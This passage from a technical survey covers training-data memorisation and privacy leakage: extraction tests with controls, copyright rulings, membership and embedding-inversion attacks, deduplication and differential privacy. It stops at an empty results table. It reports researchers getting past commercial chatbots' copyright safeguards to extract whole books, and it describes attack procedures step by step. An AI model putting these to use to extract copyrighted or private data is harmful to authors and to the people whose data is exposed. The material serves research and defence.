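A model can reproduce a text without having memorised it. A chatbot asked to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, where asking for repetition worked equally well on 3,000 training texts and 3,000 others.

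The same problem affects serious methods. One of them searches for a prompt that makes the model output a given text, and counts the text as memorised if the prompt is shorter than it. With Llama 2, this worked on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about missing all the shots you don't take, but also on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after Llama 2 was trained. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky quotation, but the method's success doesn't prove that it did.

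Cooper and colleagues propose a matched comparison that runs the same procedure on suspected training texts and on similar texts that the model certainly did not train on (the controls). The controls show how well the model can reproduce text that is merely predictable. A suspected text counts as memorised only if the model reproduces it better than it reproduces the controls.

They turn this into a conformal test, a statistical method based on ranks. The tester gives each of N controls W₁ to W_N a score, such as the probability that the model produces the text from its opening, and scores the candidate s in exactly the same way. Then

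$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ \mathrm{score}(W_i)\ge \mathrm{score}(s)\}}{N+1}$$

and the tester claims memorisation if this value is no higher than a false positive rate fixed in advance. With 999 controls and a rate of 1%, the candidate must beat the tenth-highest control. If four controls score at least as high as the candidate, the value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and it passes. With only 50 controls the lowest possible value is 1/51, or about 2%, so no candidate could pass at 1%.

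The guarantee holds because a non-member of the same kind as the controls is equally likely to land at any rank among the N + 1 texts, so its chance of landing in the top 1% is at most 1%. The random nine-digit numbers that Zhang and colleagues suggested to news publishers work on the same principle, except that the publisher makes the ranks random by design. In this test, the tester instead has to find controls that resemble the candidates. A candidate that fails the test may still be memorised, since another prompt might make the model produce it.

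Short matches can make extraction look more common than it is, as a test on Wikipedia shows. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024, after its training data ended. Given 50 tokens, the model completed the next 10 exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the controls, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was no more than the model achieved on text it hadn't trained on. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% for training passages and 0.04% for controls. The control rate comes from a single passage, whose text turned out to have been in the training data.

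A 10-token continuation therefore needs a far higher probability than a 50-token one to count as evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues used controls to set the threshold at 0.95 for 10 tokens and 0.0000089 for 50. They then subtracted the false positive rate, about 0.1%, from the share of training passages that passed, and found memorisation in 2.64% of passages with 50-token continuations and 1.06% with 10-token ones.

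The controls are newer than the candidates, a weakness shared with WikiMIA, the membership benchmark that a simple word-based classifier could beat. Entries about recent events may be harder for a model to predict for that reason alone. The estimated false positive rate would then be too low, and the true share of false positives at 10 tokens could be above 24%. The age difference seems unlikely to explain the gap at 50 tokens, where almost no control came out word for word.

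Cooper applies the same reasoning to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which reports that fine-tuned commercial models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. That figure counts every run of five matching words across 100 attempts at each excerpt, so the model writes about 100 times as much text as the book contains. The prompts also include detailed summaries of the excerpts, which may reveal some of the wording. The study removes some of this overlap but has no controls, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is memorisation. It also reports unbroken copies of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as extraction.

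### Memorised but out of reach

A single book has no population of similar texts to sample, so Cooper and colleagues compared pairs of books by the same author. One book in each pair was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, and the other, the control, was published after the training data ended. They scored every overlapping 50-token window in both books, given the 50 tokens before it. After removing quotations from older works (the control for *The Hunger Games*, for instance, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven"), they used the control's highest score as the threshold for the earlier book. This method gives no certified error rate, and the threshold depends on how well the control matches the earlier book.

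The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Even such small probabilities can be evidence of memorisation, because a 50-token passage has a probability of 10⁻²⁷ when the model gives each token about 0.29 on average, and no window of the matching new book's own prose had a higher probability than that. By this measure, the model had memorised 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but almost nothing of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. With thresholds 100,000 times as high, the first three figures were still 28.4%, 46.4% and 55.6%.

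Much of this text will never appear in an output. It would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ at least once. At a thousand queries per second, those attempts would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for text that passes the matched comparison and that the model is also nearly certain to produce within a realistic number of queries. With a limit of 100,000 queries per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies, or 18.7% if near-copies count.

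Other studies use different thresholds for extraction. Satvaty and colleagues count a passage as extractable if the model would produce it at least about once in nine million attempts. They tested what happens when a system places a retrieved document before the prompt, as many commercial assistants do. This lowered extraction overall, but passages far above the threshold stayed extractable, and a few became extractable only with the added document. Passages near the threshold were the most likely to change status, but they pose only a remote risk, so the passages that stayed extractable in every condition are the more important result.

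### Can a model reproduce text it never saw?

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu et al., 2025) and *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) argue that extraction is not reliable evidence of memorisation, because models sometimes reproduce real text that was not in their training data in that exact form. If they are right, even a long matching passage is weak evidence that a model memorised it.

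Cooper and colleagues reply that the supposedly unseen texts often have near-copies in the training data. A model that trained on a speech with different punctuation has, for practical purposes, trained on the speech. They add that the failure of one extraction method isn't evidence against another that sets its threshold using matched controls. Because a model choosing tokens at random could eventually produce any text, the relevant measure is how many attempts it needs to produce a passage compared with similar text from outside the training data. For extractable passages, the difference can be many orders of magnitude.

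The reply is convincing about memorisation but doesn't answer the whole objection. The Wikipedia controls support Zhang and colleagues' assumption that long word-for-word output almost never happens by chance, at least when the output is 50 tokens long. But as with their random numbers, a match doesn't show whose copy of the text the developer used.

### Books from commercial systems

Open models let researchers compute probabilities directly. Commercial systems return only text, and their developers add safeguards against reproducing copyrighted works. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books from four of them. They counted only long stretches of near-verbatim text, which rules out scattered short matches. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

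| System | Share of the book extracted | Safeguards bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

This book was an extreme case. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that an open Llama model was already known to have memorised heavily, and most of their attempts recovered 10% or less. However, they recovered nearly all of two copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These results can't be used to rank the four systems, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 also refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorised much more than they recovered.

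The companies have since released several generations of models, so the percentages don't describe current products. They do show that commercial models had memorised entire books and that their safeguards did not reliably prevent extraction. Ahmed and colleagues notified the companies in September 2025, and their method still worked on some of the systems in December. Cooper is a co-author of this study and of the *Gatsby*, Wikipedia and book-pair experiments, so much of the recent evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers.

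### Memorisation in court

Copyright law gives authors control over copies of their work, so it matters legally whether a model's weights contain a copy. The first court to rule that they can was the Munich Regional Court, in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. GEMA sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced large parts of nine songs' lyrics in response to simple requests. The court largely upheld GEMA's claims on 11 November 2025, including its claim for damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). It treated both the outputs and the lyrics memorised in the model as infringing copies. European law allows some copying for automated analysis of text and data, but the court held that this exception doesn't cover training that leads to memorisation, as De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains.

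OpenAI appealed that ruling in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the lower court repeated its view in July 2026, when it ruled against the music generator Suno over six songs and compared memorisation in the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store a work imperfectly. An English court reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, finding that the image-generation model Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy.

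American courts have instead mostly considered whether copying works to train a model is fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In 2025 two California judges ruled for the developers on this question. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training was fair use but that building a general library of pirated books was not, and the parties later settled, according to Contreras (2026). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the plaintiffs in neither case showed that the model could output substantial parts of their work. The later extraction results could therefore affect other cases.

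In the first American appeals ruling on AI training, the Third Circuit found on 29 September 2026 that Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright, according to Authors Alliance's critical commentary *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). Ross had built a search tool from material derived from Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points. The judges stressed that it was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, so the ruling doesn't settle much about memorisation in language models.

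Two pending copyright cases may settle more. In New York, OpenAI, Microsoft and the authors and publishers suing them have all asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair-use question without a trial. He accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). In California, music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. At a hearing in late October, the judge complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

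No American court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of what it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to find that it is only where extracting the work is straightforward. (Lemley has represented AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic, in several copyright lawsuits.) Under that test, the 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama 3.1 can produce within 100,000 queries per passage would matter more than the 68.5% it has memorised, though even 100,000 queries is hardly straightforward. If the weights contain a copy of a book, anyone who downloads the model makes another copy, even if they never ask for the text. A business that installs an open model on its own servers could therefore infringe copyright unless fair use or another exception applied.

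## Leakage from image models and from embeddings

Image generators can reproduce training images outright. An image encoder outputs only a list of numbers, so it can't write out its training data as GPT-2 does, but those numbers still reveal something about the training images. Embeddings also leak information about the inputs they were computed from, even if no model ever trained on those inputs. A company that stores embeddings of its customers' messages may therefore be storing most of the messages' content.

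### Membership inference on image encoders

An encoder such as SimCLR produces similar embeddings for altered copies of the same image. If the encoder is overfitted, these embeddings are more similar for its training images than for new ones. *EncoderMI* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference in a membership attack, which infers whether an image was in the training data. The attack needs only black-box access to an encoder that returns embeddings.

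1. Collect images, ideally of the kind that the target encoder trained on, and split them in half.
2. Train a shadow encoder on one half. The attacker now has an encoder whose members and non-members are known.
3. Make 10 altered copies of each image by random cropping, recolouring and so on. Embed them with the shadow encoder and compute the cosine similarity of every pair, which gives 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 numbers.
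4. Sort the 45 numbers and train a small classifier to tell members from non-members by them.
5. Make 10 altered copies of the image in question, embed them with the target encoder, and give the 45 similarities to the classifier.

In tests with equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was right 96.5% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, when the attacker knew the type of training data, the encoder's architecture and its training method. It was right 88.7% of the time when the attacker knew none of these. Four attacks designed for classifiers were right 47% to 55% of the time on the same kind of encoder.

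However, the test conditions favoured the attacker. Each encoder was trained for 1,600 passes over only 10,000 images, and the attack became less accurate as the training set grew. On CIFAR-10, the best version of the attack flagged 93.5% of members and about 10% of non-members. If one candidate image in a hundred were a member, only about 8% of the images it flagged would be members.

Liu and colleagues also report an accuracy of 66% to 75% on CLIP, but this is much weaker evidence. OpenAI did not publish CLIP's training data, so they presumed that images from Google and Flickr searches were members. To get images that were certainly not in the training data, they joined pairs of downloaded photographs into single pictures. Two random crops of such a picture can show two different photographs, and their embeddings would then differ regardless of CLIP's training data. The attack may therefore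 have detected the joins, much as attacks on WikiMIA may have detected dates.

One defence is to stop training early. As training continued, copies of a member became more similar to each other and copies of a non-member became less similar, so a shorter run leaves a smaller difference for the attack to detect. But Liu and colleagues found that stopping early also made the classifiers built on the encoder less accurate.

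*EncoderMI* found that an image's embedding alone, without embeddings of altered copies, gave no useful information about membership. *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* (2025) reports that a single embedding does reveal membership for some contrastive training methods. *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that corrupts an image and measures how far its embedding moves, since a training image's embedding should move less. Many of these models return only text, in which case the attacker can measure how much the text changes instead.

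### Déjà vu memorisation

Membership inference determines only whether an example was in the training data. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) tested whether an encoder also retains details of particular training images. In their example, they used the embedding of a patch showing only water to infer that the full training photograph contained a black swan.

Such a guess might come from ordinary correlation, since any good encoder can link a crop showing a basketball player to a basketball. To distinguish correlation from memorisation, Meehan and colleagues split ImageNet into three parts and trained one encoder on part A and another on part B. They cut a background patch from an image in part A, embedded it with the first encoder, and found the labelled images in the third part with the closest embeddings. The most common label among these was the guess.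 They repeated this with the second encoder, which had never trained on that image. If both encoders lead to the right object, correlation is enough to explain the result, but if only the first does, it has probably memorised the image.

Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, put the same idea as a definition. An encoder f has memorised an image with background v and object t if some predictor h satisfies

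$$h(f,v)=t\quad\text{while}\quad \arg\max_{t'}\ \mu(t'\mid v)\neq t$$

where μ(t′ | v) is the probability of object t′ given that background in the data as a whole. Suppose 60% of photographs with such a patch of water show ducks and 5% show black swans. The best guess without memorisation is a duck, so a correct guess of "black swan" counts as memorisation.

For encoders trained with VICReg, a method that uses no labels, the first encoder alone identified the object in more than 15% of its training images after 1,000 passes over the data. The second encoder alone succeeded on fewer than 5%, which can only be luck. Assuming the first encoder was lucky equally often, Meehan and colleagues concluded that it had memorised at least 10% of its training set. Some of what it retained was more specific than the labels. Patches from photographs of European and American badgers led to other badgers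 of the same species, although ImageNet puts both species under one label.

Longer training made memorisation much worse. Between 250 and 1,000 passes through the training data, the gap between the two encoders' accuracy on their most confident guesses grew from under 10 percentage points to over 30. A standard check for overfitting, which compares a simple classifier's accuracy on training and test images, did not reveal the change. Models trained with Barlow Twins also memorised far more than those trained with SimCLR, though classifiers built on the two were about equally accurate.

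As an attack, déjà vu needs only black-box access to embeddings, but the attacker must already have part of the actual training image, which Meehan and colleagues acknowledge is hard to get. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) objects that the test also requires labelled images from the same kind of data, and that it relies on cropping, which not all training methods use. The main déjà vu results come from a small extra network that sits on top of the encoder and that developers usually discard. Using the encoder's own output lowered the scores considerably, but Meehan and colleagues could still reconstruct some training images from it.

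### Captions and objects in CLIP

CLIP trains on images with captions, so Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, started from the caption instead of the background. They embedded a training caption, found the public images closest to it, and listed the objects in those images. A caption rarely mentions everything in a photograph, so if the retrieved images share many of the unmentioned objects, the model may have retained them from the original. They again used a second model, trained on separate data, to estimate how many of these objects correlation alone would recover.

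They scored each model on the share of its listed objects that really were in the training image, then counted how often each model did better:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\#\{\text{target better}\}-\#\{\text{reference better}\}}{\#\{\text{training pairs}\}}$$

The gap between the target and reference models was 9.1% for a CLIP model trained on 10 million pairs. A gap of 9% would result if, for example, the target model did better on 300 of 1,000 pairs and the reference model on 210, with ties on the rest. The measure ignores how large each difference is, so 9.1% is not the share of images the model had memorised. Memorisation decreased as the training set grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs, but a small number of pairs remained heavily exposed.

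Hiding 30% of the caption tokens at random during training reduced the gap to 3.4% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 25.2% to 24.1%. Stopping after a tenth of the usual training left some memorisation and also reduced accuracy. *Captured by Captions* (2025) measures memorisation directly from the embeddings instead, and reports reducing it with no loss of performance. It also points out that counting objects misses other details a model can memorise, such as where things are in the picture. *MultiMem* (2026) extends the study of memorisation to models that also embed audio.

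Training a second model as a reference is impractical for anyone testing a large released encoder. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary classifier that learns to guess the object from the background, or, for CLIP, with an existing text encoder. They found that released image encoders memorised less than the same kinds of encoder trained on 300,000 images. They suspect this is because the released encoders had larger training sets, although Meehan and colleagues had found almost no difference between 100,000 and 500,000 images. The overall scores were similar whichever reference they used, but the references agreed on only about 40% of individual images. The test is therefore better suited to comparing encoders than to proving that one memorised a particular photograph.

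### Training images from diffusion models

Most image generators are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to an image and the network learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, usually guided by a written prompt.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, recovered training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open generator trained on 160 million images. The attack needs only black-box access and the captions of some training images. The researchers took the 350,000 images with the most near-duplicates in the training data and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in total. A generator normally produces a different picture each time, so they looked for captions where at least 10 of the 500 pictures were nearly identical. Many pictures matched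 only because they had the same grey background. To exclude these, they divided each picture into 16 tiles and judged each pair of pictures by its worst-matching tile.

The researchers found 94 training images by a strict measure of pixel distance, and 109 when they included near-copies identified by eye, or about one in 3,200 of the images they tried. Most were photographs of a recognisable person. Nearly all had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, but the researchers had targeted such images.

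The same procedure recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated training images from Imagen, a larger Google model. This doesn't prove that Imagen leaks more, because the top 1,000 are easier targets than the top 350,000 tried on Stable Diffusion. In a more informative test, the researchers tried unusual images from each training set and recovered 3 of 500 from Imagen and none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion. Each of the three images occurred only once in Imagen's training data, so removing duplicates would not have protected them.

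The same study trained 16 small generators on random halves of CIFAR-10. It compared about a million generated pictures with the training data and identified 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the dataset. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that these generators are harder to attack because they take no prompt that an attacker could use to steer them towards a memorised image.

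Membership inference exposed far more of the training images than extraction did. With white-box access, Nasr and colleagues ran LiRA on similar small generators, using the network's error at a fixed noise level. The level matters because, for any image, the noise is easy to predict when there is little of it and too hard to predict when there is a lot. At a well-chosen level, the attack identified 71% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Averaging over several noise samples and mirrored copies raised the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate from 7% to 44%. Generators that made better pictures were easier to attack.

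Later attacks require less of the attacker. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) recovers memorised image templates from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with short everyday phrases such as "car seat cover", so the attacker no longer needs captions from the training data. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has partial protections against memorised links between captions and images, but its developers did not design those protections for such prompts. *MGE* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a membership classifier to steer the generator towards pictures that look like training data, and extracts hundreds of images from pretrained models.

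Attackers can also target fine-tuned generators, because many people share versions they have adapted to a few images of their own. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) extracts those images from the published weights. Safeguards that act during generation do not stop an attacker who has the full weights. Some other defences require careful selection of training data, which is impractical for someone with only a few pictures.

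### Recovering text from its embedding

Embedding inversion exposes users' inputs, whereas the attacks described so far expose training data. An attacker who has obtained an embedding, for instance by copying a company's database, tries to recover the text that produced it. According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), Song and Raghunathan first showed that an attacker could recover a "bag of words", the text's words without their order.

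An embedding is large enough to store a short text. BERT's 768 numbers take up 24,576 bits if each is stored in 32 bits, while any sequence of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 fits in about 480 bits. Experiments are needed to show whether the encoder preserves the wording.

Morris and colleagues tested it in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). Their program, Vec2Text, searches for the text whose embedding is closest to the one the attacker holds. With e for that embedding and φ for the encoder, the goal is

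$$\hat x=\arg\max_{x}\ \mathrm{sim}(\phi(x),\,e)$$

There are far too many possible texts to try them all, so Vec2Text makes a first guess, embeds it, and uses the difference from the target embedding to correct the wording. It then repeats the process with the corrected text. In one example, it recovered the exact original text after four rounds. It also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Lehman and colleagues had much less success extracting patients' conditions from a clinical BERT. One likely reason is that a model's weights mix the effects of every note it trained on, while an embedding represents just one.

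Vec2Text needs many queries to the encoder and a training set of texts paired with their embeddings from that encoder, but it does not need the encoder's weights. If the encoder is a commercial service, an attacker can become a customer to make the queries and collect the training pairs. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) builds on the Vec2Text code to attack commercial encoders.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces ZSinvert, a method that removes the need to train a separate program for every encoder. It still queries the encoder, but far less often. It recovers the key meaning of a text, which may be all an attacker wants from a confidential message.

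### Translating between embedding spaces

Until 2025, a company could hope to protect stolen embeddings by keeping its encoder private. Two encoders give the same text completely different numbers, so an attacker without the right encoder couldn't collect pairs of texts and embeddings for training, or check guesses about the original text.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) weakened that protection with vec2vec, which translates embeddings from one encoder's space into another's. The attacker needs a collection of the stolen embeddings and an encoder of their own, but no access to the original encoder and no texts embedded by both encoders. This works because different encoders arrange texts in similar ways. Two medical notes are probably close together in both spaces, and both far from a football report. Vec2vec learns to map each space to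 a shared one so that these relationships match. The attacker can then analyse the translated embeddings with tools built for their own encoder.

The translated embeddings were close to those the second encoder would have produced, even for encoders with different designs and training data. Jha and colleagues report that the translated embeddings carry enough information to classify the underlying documents and infer sensitive attributes. The result is weaker than Vec2Text's word-for-word recovery, but the attack requires much less access.

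*mini-vec2vec* (2025) simplifies translation by using linear transformations, and *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) extends it to matching embeddings across different kinds of data, again without paired examples. If this matching becomes reliable, an attacker could use a text encoder to help interpret stolen embeddings of photographs.

### Attribute inference and stored embeddings

In attribute inference, the attacker works out one sensitive fact, such as whether a patient has diabetes, without recovering the whole text. An attacker who can query the encoder can embed their own notes about patients with and without diabetes, train a classifier on those embeddings, and run it on the stolen ones. With vec2vec, an attacker can do something similar without access to the original encoder.

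Researchers also use the term for inferring facts about people in a model's training data. As Kokhlikyan and colleagues note, Jayaraman and Evans found that most such attacks work equally well on people outside the training data. The attacks mainly exploit correlations, so their success is poor evidence that the model memorised anyone's data. Déjà vu tests therefore subtract the effect of these correlations.

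Stored embeddings can leak a person's information even if the encoder memorised nothing, because each embedding is computed from that person's own text. To demonstrate a leak, an attack must still do better than guessing from general statistics. If 90% of a clinic's patients have high blood pressure, a classifier that predicts the condition with 90% accuracy may have learned nothing from the embeddings.

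This risk matters most for vector databases, which store embeddings so that software can find the documents most similar to a query. Many AI assistants use them to look up a company's files. A company might keep the documents itself and send only the embeddings to an outside storage provider, believing that nobody can recover the text from them. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* recommends the same precautions for embeddings as for raw text, and the later attacks strengthen that advice. The database therefore needs the same access controls as the documents, and a company that deletes a customer's messages must also delete the embeddings of those messages.

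The risk is greatest when the embeddings come from a commercial encoder that anyone can query. With a private encoder, the published attacks recover topics and attributes more readily than exact wording. All of these attacks require the embeddings themselves, so someone who can only run searches and read the results can't carry them out directly.

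## Reducing leakage by deduplication, differential privacy and unlearning

A developer can reduce leakage before training by cleaning the data, during training by limiting how much any one item can change the weights, and after training by editing the model or checking its outputs. Later measures are generally weaker because the weights may already encode the training text by then.

### Removing repeated text

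Web text contains a lot of repetition. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times in C4, a large collection of web pages, although its creators had already tried to remove repeated paragraphs. Each copy of a text pushes a model's weights in the same direction, and the rate at which the model generates that text grows faster than the number of copies. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated a sequence with 10 copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one.

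Comparing every document with every other would take far too long, so Lee and colleagues used two faster methods. The first finds exact repeats by joining the whole dataset into one long text and sorting all its endings alphabetically, which puts endings that start with the same passage next to each other. For example, the sorted endings of "banana" are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana, and the neighbours "ana" and "anana" both start with the repeated "ana". The method then deletes any repeat of at least 50 tokens.

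The other method, MinHash, finds whole documents that are nearly the same, such as advertisements that differ only in the name of a city. It treats each document as a set of five-token runs and computes a short fingerprint of the set. If two documents have a share s of their combined runs in common, the program picks them out for closer comparison with probability

$$1-(1-s^{20})^{450}$$

That probability is 99.5% when s is 0.8, 30% when it is 0.7 and 0.04% when it is 0.5. The cut-off is therefore fairly sharp, and documents with moderate overlap stay in the dataset.

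Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on three versions of C4 and generated 100,000 unprompted texts from each. After one pass over the original data, 1.93% of the tokens in the model's output belonged to copied passages of at least 50 tokens. The share was 0.19% for the model trained without near-duplicate documents and 0.14% for the one trained without exact repeats. Both models predicted unseen text about as well as the original model, and sometimes better. Kandpal and colleagues generated a million texts from each of two of these models and found that deduplication reduced the number of distinct training sequences in the output from 1,427,212 to 68,090.

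Deduplication made copying rare, but an attacker with a reference model could still tell copied output from new output almost as well as before, with an AUC of 0.87 compared with 0.88. The AUC for the zlib score fell more, from 0.76 to 0.67.

### What deduplication misses

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much a near-copy contributes to memorisation. They planted artificial 100-token passages and altered copies of them in the training data of four models, then used membership inference to measure how well each model had memorised the originals. A copy with 10 tokens replaced contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much as an exact copy, so two such near-copies contributed more than one exact copy. A copy with half its tokens replaced still contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much.

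Near-copies are common even in deduplicated data. In SlimPajama, a dataset without duplicate documents, a passage with 1,000 exact repeats has on average another 3,000 near-copies that differ from it by about a tenth. An earlier version of the work, *Mosaic Memory* (2024), suggests using near-copies for "copyright traps", unique passages that some authors hide in their pages, repeated up to 1,000 times, to test later whether a model trained on those pages. Deduplication would delete exact repeats, but slightly varied ones survive it, and models memorise them almost as well.

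Shilov and colleagues found that near-copies reinforce each other mostly through shared tokens, and that shared meaning adds little. But an experiment with invented biographies suggests that rewording a text does not protect the people in it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on many paraphrases of each biography and could still recover personal details. An attacker who knew only the person's name did better against the larger model when it had been trained on many paraphrases than when it had been trained on as many exact copies. The results are compatible because Shilov and colleagues measured memory for wording, while Wei and colleagues measured memory for facts.

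*Hubble* also tested how dataset size, model size and timing affect memorisation. It inserted each test text between 0 and 256 times, at random, into the training data of models with 1 or 8 billion weights. For the same number of copies, models memorised a text less when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion, and the larger model needed fewer copies to memorise it. The 1-billion-weight model forgot the texts by the end of training if they appeared only in the first quarter, but memorised more than usual if they all appeared in the last quarter. That fits the finding in *OLMo-Detect* that curated problems from late in training were the easiest to detect. A developer who has to train on sensitive text should therefore use it early, though most developers use their best data late.

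A shortage of data also makes deduplication less effective. According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), developers have exhausted the high-quality public text and now train on the same data several times. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes over the data roughly tripled the copying of training text, for both rare and common texts.

Deduplication does not remove a password or diagnosis that occurs only once, but developers can search for such details before training. In April 2026 OpenAI released an open-weight model that finds and masks personal information in text. No detector, however, recognises everything that somebody might want to keep private.

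### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the influence of every training item, whether or not anyone has recognised it as sensitive. Training involves random choices, so the same dataset can produce many different models. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one item and any set S of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

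A small ε means that adding or removing the item hardly changes which models are likely to result. The δ allows for a very small probability that the limit fails.

This puts a ceiling on every membership attack. If S is the set of models that would lead an attacker to call the item a member, the definition becomes

$$\mathrm{TPR}\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$$

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so no attack can have a true positive rate above 0.74% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, and the formula allows an attack to identify nearly every member of the training set. Real attacks may identify far fewer, but then the protection comes from the weakness of the attacks, not from the guarantee.

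The usual method is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training:

1. Pick a random batch, including each training item with a fixed small probability.
2. Compute each item's gradient separately. This is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the change the item alone would call for.
3. Clip the gradients. If a gradient is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise with standard deviation σC to each number in the total.
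5. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.
6. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

Suppose a model has two weights, the clipping limit C is 1, and the batch has three items with gradients (3, 4), (0.3, 0.4) and (0, −0.6). The first gradient has length 5, so it is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8), while the others don't change. The total is then (0.9, 0.6). Without clipping it would be (3.3, 3.8), almost all of it from the first item. Adding noise of (0.5, −0.7) makes the total (1.4, −0.1) and the average about (0.47, −0.03). The first item changes the total by at most 1 and the noise is of similar size, so someone who sees the result can't reliably tell whether that item was in the batch.

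The noise also nearly hides what the three items had in common. Private training needs huge batches because the shared part of the gradients grows with the number of items, while the noise stays the same size. Adding weights to the model increases the total noise, because every weight gets its own. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) therefore recommends a much smaller model and a much larger batch than a developer would otherwise choose.

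The guarantee covers the weights, so it holds for any prompt and for an attacker who downloads the model. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that a hosted model doesn't need this much protection, since its users see only outputs, and that the extra protection lowers quality. However, it is the right standard for a model with public weights.

### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 as the largest open language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. The model has 1 billion weights, and Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens as its earlier model Gemma 2. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. The model therefore processed about 53 trillion tokens, or about four times the size of the dataset. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤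 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence.

The developers also ran the usual 50-token extraction test on about a million training samples. They found no exact copies and no continuations within a 10% edit distance, while every earlier Gemma model they tested produced some. The test misses text that a model produces only occasionally, so the result is best read as a check for implementation errors, and the differential privacy guarantee provides stronger assurance.

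The cost in ability is large, as these test scores (in per cent) show:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B, not private | GPT-2, 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
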